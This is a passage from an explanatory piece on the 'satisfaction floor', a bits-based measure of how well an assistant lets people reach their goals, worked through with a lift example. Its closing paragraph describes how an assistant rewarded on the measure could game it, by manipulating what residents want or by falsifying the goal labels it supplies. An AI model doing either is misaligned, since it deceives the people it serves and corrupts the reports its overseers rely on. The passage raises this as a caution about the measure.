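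The logs have to divide use into separate attempts and record which goal the person was pursuing in each and which of the $N$ goals she achieved. Software can often identify what she achieved from the record of events, but someone usually has to ask her what she was pursuing or assign her the goal. Both $\bar P$ and $\bar K$ are ordinary averages, so a few hundred attempts give a usable estimate. The bound assumes that people pursue all their goals equally often, which they rarely do. If someone wants floor 6 nine times in ten, the logs need enough attempts at the other floors to give each goal equal weight.

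The satisfaction floor uses only what happened when people pursued goals they actually had. Unlike goal-attainment power, it doesn't need a goal-conditioned policy, so overrating $\beta$ or leaving a tremor out of the model can't distort it. It does depend on the quality of the labels and on the list of goals. Suppose the assistant installs the two large buttons and residents go on wanting all eight floors equally often. They succeed on about 25% of rides, and the bound is 0.08 bits. If they stop asking for the other six floors and someone shortens the list to match, the bound rises to 0.86 bits. An assistant's designers should therefore decide on the list of goals before they change the screen, and keep to it afterward.

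A high value should also be checked against the sign of $\bar P - \bar K/N$, which shows whether people are doing better or worse than chance. If the lift never took anyone to the floor they wanted, the bound would still be 0.19 bits, because events would reveal something about people's wishes.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues intend the satisfaction floor as a measurement, not a training signal, because rewarding a system for its own measurement corrupts the measurement. An assistant rewarded for a high value could raise it without helping anyone, for example by talking people into wanting whatever was easiest to provide. If it also supplied the labels, it could record every resident as having wanted the floor where the lift stopped. $\bar P$ would then be 100%, and the unsteady user would appear to have the full 3 bits.
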